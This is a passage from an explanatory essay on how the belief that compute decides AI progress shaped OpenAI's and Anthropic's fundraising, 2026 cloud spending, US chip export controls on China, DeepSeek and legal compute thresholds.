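Sutskever attributed this to a change in engineering. Previously, more machines had let a laboratory run more experiments at once, which gave Google little advantage over a university. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips, so a large cluster could run one experiment 100 times bigger than a single machine could, in about the same time. He concluded that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

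In July 2017 he proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, but thought OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability, or AGI) with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 chips.

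Sutskever based these plans not on a fitted curve but on OpenAI's experience training agents to play the video game Dota 2, which improved as the company added machines. His July email also predicted that robotics would be completely solved within three years, so it is evidence of how strongly he believed in compute, but not that he could forecast what compute would achieve.

Musk's later emails are mostly about Google. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google, and that December he wrote that it needed billions of dollars a year and even several hundred million would not be enough. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so they are poor evidence about which side behaved well. They are still quite good evidence that both sides thought compute was decisive.

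### A trend in compute and an essay on its history

OpenAI publicly made the case for compute in May 2018 with *AI and compute*. Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Hernandez estimated the compute behind well-known AI results and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given a 7-fold increase over the same period. The remaining factor of about 43,000 came from specialised chips, running more chips in parallel and researchers' willingness to pay for them.

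This trend describes how much compute researchers used, not how much they gained from it. The analysis's only observation about gains is that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably in many areas. Its financial reason to expect further growth in compute use is that the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

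According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. OpenAI published its scaling laws and GPT-3 in that period, so neither immediately led to much larger runs.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case of the time for relying on computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers tried to program in an understanding of the game, but a program relying on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used more computation beat methods based on hand-written knowledge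 of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision followed the same pattern. Building in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, but progress then levelled off.

Sutton's argument supports a spending race much less than its reputation suggests. It relies on computation getting cheaper, which favors researchers who choose the right methods and wait. At the pace of Moore's law, compute per dollar takes over six years to grow tenfold. A company that wants ten times as much compute next year has to spend ten times as much, and Sutton doesn't estimate what it would gain. He also picked cases where relying on computation succeeded, so they can't show how often it fails to help.

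### The money raised in 2019

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a company that outsiders could invest in. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) gave compute as a main reason, saying that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computational power and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the original nonprofit. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

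Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) wrote in its announcement that it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that it would license some of its technology instead of building a product. In October, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019).

In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, thought the company was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning, according to *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that became a court exhibit. Scott admitted that he had dismissed the leading AI laboratories while they were competing at games, but he changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure for language. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language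 model with 340 million parameters, because its systems were inadequate. Google was already using such models to improve search and Gmail. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, forwarded Scott's email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted a deal with OpenAI.

The January 2020 paper therefore came too late to have caused OpenAI's turn to large-scale fundraising or Microsoft's first investment. Unpublished results might have contributed to the 2019 deals, since Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the development of scaling laws to 2019. But Scott's stated reason was Google's lead. The public copy has large redactions, which may hide other reasons. The 2017 emails came too early for unpublished scaling results to explain them.

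To some extent, a belief in scale also led to the scaling laws. According to Anthropic, some of its future founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems did better, guessed that the training budget might matter most, and then made the idea precise by fitting scaling laws. The results helped justify GPT-3, which took about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2. So the laws probably affected what OpenAI trained with its money more than its decision to raise it. Later fundraisers could also cite the laws, which were more persuasive than a belief in scale alone.

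### Anthropic in 2023 and Altman in 2025

*Core views on AI safety* argues from the scaling laws that if more computation reliably makes AI more capable, and companies keep buying more of it, very capable systems could arrive within a decade whatever any single laboratory does. Anthropic expected the computation used in the largest training runs to grow about a thousandfold in five years, and noted that training still cost far less than the Hubble telescope or the Large Hadron Collider.

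Anthropic then argued that a company concerned with safety must build frontier models itself, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that researchers need to see how safety changes with scale, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from them.

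The compute forecast looks too high so far, at least for Anthropic. The company guessed that the best models of 2023 used 50 times GPT-3's compute, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Growth at the predicted rate would have brought that to roughly 10²⁷ by 2026, whereas most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶. The forecast concerned the industry's largest training runs, so a few secret runs could still match it. But Anthropic's models improved very quickly with far less training compute than the forecast implied.

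Altman (2025), in *Three Observations*, made a broader economic case:

- A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
- The social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases.

Altman wrote that a company could apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money and get predictable gains, and that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. However, the scaling laws he cited predict loss, and the link between loss and intelligence is much less certain.

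The conclusion depends mainly on his claim about value. One unit of intelligence here means the gain from ten times the resources. If each unit makes a model ten times as valuable, every dollar earns the same return however much a company spends. If each unit makes the model only three times as valuable, the return per dollar falls by 70% with every tenfold increase in spending, and investment should eventually stop. If value grows faster than exponentially, each unit multiplies value by more than the last, and the multiple will at some point exceed ten. Altman offered no measurements of this value. Falling costs also make a lead less durable, because a competitor could offer the same level of AI a year later at a tenth of the cost.

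### Does the reasoning feed the race?

Critics object that a company that joins a race because it distrusts its competitors makes the race faster. Much of this history fits the objection. Altman proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google, and Microsoft funded it because of Google. Musk then left and started xAI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more specific complaint. Anthropic's leaders allegedly gave early staff and investors the impression that they would not push the frontier, then released models that did, starting with Claude 3 Opus. They also never specified what evidence would make them stop scaling.

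In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged a trade-off: it feared that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it publicly until the gap between it and other companies' products had narrowed. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, states that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, so securing too little compute or botching a major pretraining run would damage that work.

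This is a reasonable defence of staying near the frontier but a weak defence of leading it. Research on advanced models requires an advanced model, not the most advanced one, and by late 2026 Anthropic's public models had the highest scores on the company's own capabilities index. Anthropic's best further argument is that a leader has more influence over rules and other companies, as Amodei tries to show with his calls for pacing. Nobody can observe how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic, but Scott's email suggests that Google and Microsoft had enough commercial reasons to compete anyway.

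### Spending in 2026

The four largest cloud and internet companies spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the figures from the companies' earnings reports.

| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
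| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the company's total, and the rest includes its shopping business. The companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion for the latest 12 months.

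An amendment of 10 November to Anthropic's share-offering filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with the last in 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months of the end of September, more than four times the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. Two weeks earlier, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, had reported a much lower total from the original filing, though the two totals may not cover the same obligations.

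Even if Anthropic leaves the computing capacity idle, it owes minimum payments to three cloud companies. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Anthropic pays only as the companies deliver that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Adding these sums to the capital spending in the table would count some chips twice, because the cloud companies build data centres partly to serve such contracts.

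OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in its latest reported quarter, to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to documents it gave to investors (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 the quarter before. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, and an operating loss is not the same as cash spent (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). The adjusted loss for the quarter was larger than the hardware budget with which Sutskever had hoped to build AGI.

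### Training and serving

Part of this spending has nothing to do with scaling laws, because a company needs chips in proportion to customer demand even if it never trains a larger model. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying in October that demand still exceeded supply. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew 48%, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Meta told investors that its Muse models took a lot of computing power to run, and that it expected to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

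A rough calculation suggests that final training runs account for only a small share of Anthropic's costs. In the first half of 2026, the company spent 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion, on compute and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). At the speed in the European Commission's worked example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 57 million chip-hours. Assuming a chip-hour costs $3, the run would cost about $170 million, or 2% of that spending. A run ten times larger would account for 19%.

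The other 98% or 81% covers experiments, synthetic data and failed runs as well as serving customers. The companies don't publish the split, and it can't be worked out from cloud revenue because some cloud customers are themselves training models. *AI and compute* noted in 2018 that most neural-network computation already went to using models, and that companies could switch those chips to training. A company with a large fleet built for customers can therefore also do large training runs, even if it didn't build the fleet for that purpose.

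The contracts still depend on future growth. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue. A year later they were 55% of revenue, because revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had already ordered. Kahn (2026) warned in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the same arrangement would hurt if growth stopped, since Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its bills remain. The arrangement also makes slowing down more expensive, because a company that delayed its next model for safety reasons, and lost customers as a result, would still owe the minimum payments.

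## Government measures: chip export controls and compute thresholds

The US government began restricting China's access to AI chips in October 2022. Since 2023, lawmakers have also used training compute to decide which models their rules cover. Both measures are based on the belief, which AI companies already held, that computing power largely determines what a developer can do.

### Why compute is easy to regulate

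*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. A government can keep chips from a buyer because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy a file. Chips are also easy to count, and a large cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity.

Several laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. An H100 chip can do at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40% of that speed, one chip does 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so reaching the threshold in that time takes about 29,000 chips. The European Commission's example, used earlier, implies about half of the maximum speed, so it gives a slightly smaller number of chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the cluster needs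 about 41 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

The chip supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the chips also need special high-speed memory, which is in short supply. A government with influence over any of these steps can restrict the whole industry, and the United States applies its rules even to foreign-made chips if they depend on American technology.

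These properties make compute controllable, but they don't show how much a government gains by controlling it. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, taking away 90% of a rival's compute raises the loss of the rival's models by only about 12%. Sastry, Heim and their colleagues also warn that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

### The first limits and the chips that Nvidia built to fit them

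The 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded both 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in the speed of its connections to other chips and 4,800 on a performance score. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Chips usually work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is about the same at any precision.

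Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China. It did arithmetic as fast as the H100 and scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it was legal because its connections to other chips ran at only 400 GB/s.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, dropped the connection limit and kept the score, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also restricted weaker chips with a high score for their area, so that buyers couldn't get the same power from many small chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes the revision as an attempt to close loopholes and limit China's ability to buy or make such chips.

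Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed just below the new limits. The scores in the table follow from the chips' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Needs a licence since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Legal until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Legal until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
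| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Officials normally refuse a licence |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's score but faster memory. A chip generating text has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token, so memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for pretraining but a good one for running finished models. It was also useful for reinforcement learning, since much of that stage consists of generating answers. A limit based on arithmetic made sense when pretraining was the main way to improve a model, but less so once reasoning models appeared.

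### From the diffusion rule to the H200

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule exempted the United States and 18 allies from most limits, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains. Most other countries got a quota equal to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, and large data-centre operators could apply for more if they met security standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to reduce the risk from unchecked spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters while giving industry a predictable three-year plan.

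Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. A year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*, the bureau had to confirm that a 2023 licence requirement still covered companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies were located.

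The administration also changed its mind about individual chips. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump allowed sales of the much faster H200, with the government taking 25%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule in January. Officials now decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 GB/s. The score is more than four times the 2023 limit, and both numbers are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X. The exporter must certify that:

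- it has sent China at most half as many of that chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States
- the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them
- the buyer will screen remote users
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample in the United States

The last condition means that chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States, where the government can charge the 25% as a tariff.

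From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million, according to records released by a House committee and cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

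In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of the approved H200s had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong without Chinese permission to enter the mainland. At the speed assumed above, those 600,000 chips could carry out twenty training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

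Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, did not explain why. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all the stored chips, they would have cost only $4,000 each, so most of them must have been sold in other quarters or be part of sales that Nvidia had not completed.

### Rented and smuggled chips

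Chinese companies that can't buy export-controlled chips can rent them abroad. Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

On 19 November 2026 a new rule restricted Chinese companies' remote access to GPUs. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences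 for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

The government's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the administration's new name for AI. It also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes its own. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end. The rule appeared in the week of Trump's planned visit to China, and officials expected Beijing to respond, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

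Other chips reach China illegally. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of this and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Nobody has a reliable count of the restricted chips that have reached China. The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that they include Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be about a million H100s, or 5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power. The share is higher if many of the chips are newer models, which do more work per watt. If the estimate is even roughly right,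 China got far more restricted chips through leaks than through the licences for the H200.

### China's responses

China first retaliated by requiring licences, from August 2023, to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In 2025, just after the US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, Chinese officials questioned the company about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. They also set up their own case-by-case approvals for H200 imports. The first deliveries, in August 2026, went to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

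In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on AI. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to an existing catalogue. It would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26. The ban would cover, among other technologies, the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information networks, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it did not target any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

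China's draft controls distinguish transferring a technology from giving customers access to it, and they exempt some digital services from the controls on large models (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore keep expanding abroad under closer state supervision (The News International, *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*, 2026). The US rule of November does nearly the opposite by restricting remote access to chips. Each government is protecting what it thinks the other lacks, since the United States has more advanced chips to withhold and China wants foreign customers for its models without letting foreigners own the methods behind them.

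### DeepSeek and the size of the gap

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, gave the controls their first big public test. It reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active for each. By the 6ND rule, training used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model, yet V3 did about as well on many benchmarks. Training took about two months on 2,048 H800s, or 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments.

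In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made from V3 mainly through reinforcement learning. R1 solved about 80% of the 2024 AIME problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek later reported that training R1 from V3 had taken 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% as many as training V3.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Many people concluded from V3 that the controls had failed, but it is stronger evidence of the weakness of the 2022 limits than of a failure of export controls in general. DeepSeek's engineers also put a lot of work into getting around the H800's slow connections to other chips. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that its problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips.

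A company could rent 760 chips as fast as DeepSeek's from one data centre without triggering the new limit on remote access. Those chips could train a model like V3 in about five months, but they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore allows a company to train a useful model this way, but not one near the largest.

Estimates of the gap in capability agree that it has narrowed:

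- Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 10–15% on average over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- By October the figure was about 3%, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).
- A Mozilla report put the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the American frontier (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

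The percentages depend on the benchmarks and are hard to interpret. All these comparisons also understate the American lead if US companies hold back stronger models, as Anthropic does. The time lag is more useful because it can be compared with the gap in compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, and China 15%. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho's group estimated, this fivefold disadvantage should put a developer about 19 months behind, which is much more than the Mozilla figure.

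Part of the difference could come from rented and smuggled chips, which let Chinese companies use more compute than a count of clusters in China shows. National totals are also a poor guide to the size of the largest single training run. Another possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities this way, but analysts think it is not the only explanation. Bloomberg's analysts also credit Chinese companies with an approach that saves compute but may give up some performance.

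Chip controls do little against distillation, because a developer needs only the stronger model's answers. DeepSeek used distillation to train several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them prepared with its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several reasoning tests.

### Delay or substitution

Supporters argue that the controls work with a delay. Companies use chips for several years, so a ban has little effect until the old stock is out of date. V3 came out more than a year after the H800 ban. Meanwhile, American companies moved to chips such as the B200, which has more than twice the H800's score. The hardware gap should grow with each generation.

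The best evidence for this view is what Chinese companies try to buy. The applications to send them 3.4 million chips in about six months, and the billions of dollars Megaspeed spent on chips for Chinese customers, suggest that domestic chips were not good or plentiful enough. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of the number of H200s later stored in Hong Kong.

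Critics reply that controls speed up substitution by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang made a similar argument when he lobbied Trump to loosen the rules, saying that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. James reports that by August 2026 Chinese chips were taking over China's market and that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia. A domestic industry with guaranteed customers can improve its products, and eventually China would no longer need the chips the United States withholds.

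China was subsidising its chip industry long before the 2022 export controls, but the controls gave companies like Tencent, which had preferred Nvidia, a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers they would otherwise have ignored. Beijing's refusal to admit hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s is harder for both supporters and critics of the controls to explain. It would be strange to leave so much compute in a warehouse if compute were as decisive as supporters believe. Critics hope that loosening the controls could stop Chinese companies from switching to domestic chips. The offer of H200s should then have slowed the switch, but Beijing blocked them.

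The delay argument seems stronger for the next few years and the substitution argument for the longer term, though the evidence for both is thin. A strict ban should have made Chinese models fall behind in 2025 and 2026, but the ban was not strict, and they caught up. The November rule will be a better test of the delay argument if the government enforces it. SemiAnalysis already counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. If Chinese models keep pace after the rented capacity disappears, compute will look less decisive than supporters of the controls assume.

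### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies to a model. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the first important one.

| Measure | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Developer reports training plans, security and safety tests to the government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
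| US diffusion rule | 10²⁶ | Exporting the parameters of a closed model needs a licence | Never enforced, repealed in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Law presumes "systemic risk", so developer must test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer publishes a report on each new model, and a safety framework if its revenue exceeds $500 million | In effect since January 2026 |
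| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Duties similar to California's | Governor signed it in December 2025 |

Congress has not passed a threshold, though several bills to regulate frontier AI were before it in December 2026.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ but below the American thresholds of 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3 is below all of them, and so is R1, which took little additional compute to train. The EU can still designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none.

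The laws also differ in which compute counts toward their thresholds. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's law counts those stages and the compute used to generate synthetic data. Neither counts the compute customers use to run the model.

### The dispute over thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend thresholds as a first filter. Regulators would use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then use capability tests to help decide what the developer must do. The filter can make mistakes as long as it rarely misses a dangerous model and doesn't burden too many harmless ones. Compute suits this because it tends to rise with capability, and because a company can calculate it before training starts but can test a model's abilities only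 once the model exists. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, since they can't afford such runs.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and she called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A small model with good data and training can beat a much larger one, so a fixed threshold will miss some risky models and catch some harmless ones. According to the same paper, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, and distillation can give a developer similar abilities for much less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats such techniques as loopholes that lawmakers can narrow. New York's legislature tried to close the distillation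 loophole. As first passed, its RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Evidence since 2024 has increasingly supported Hooker's view. The compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the thresholds, but this training can greatly improve a model while adding little to the total, as it did with R1.

Inference compute doesn't count toward the threshold. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord warns that longer reasoning could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. Counting inference would be difficult because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model. He suggests that lawmakers might also cover some systems below 10²⁶. But he points out that a model can't make good use of unlimited inference. A model like GPT-4 might waste most of the compute if it were given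 100,000 times the usual amount. Heavy inference also costs money at every use, which limits how many people can exploit this gap in the rules.

Better methods weaken a fixed threshold the most. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, abilities that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, less than half of even the European threshold. The eight-month estimate is uncertain, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 6-fold to 170-fold. This is already happening, as Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

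One argument for raising compute thresholds is that the number of models above them could overwhelm regulators. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and 81 of them with more than 10²⁶. It finds that a relative threshold, set to include every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

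Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If a law is meant to catch models that could help someone build a weapon, the threshold has to fall as methods improve, and it will eventually cover models that small companies can train. If the law is meant to catch the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. A fixed number can't serve both purposes for long. A threshold set relative to the largest runs also works badly when the best models are not the ones trained with the most compute, as may now be the case at Anthropic.

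Compute thresholds are still useful as a first filter, but 10²⁶ operations is now too high to be the only one. The European limit probably still catches most frontier models, but it also catches many weaker ones. The high threshold matters less in California than it might seem, because some of SB 53's duties apply to a whole company once it has trained one model above the limit. Regulators could go further and choose which developers to supervise by their total compute, including experiments. It is also easier to count the chips in a data centre than to work out which model they were used for. But this approach would not cover a small company that fine-tunes or distils somebody else's model, so regulators would still need tests of what such models can do.
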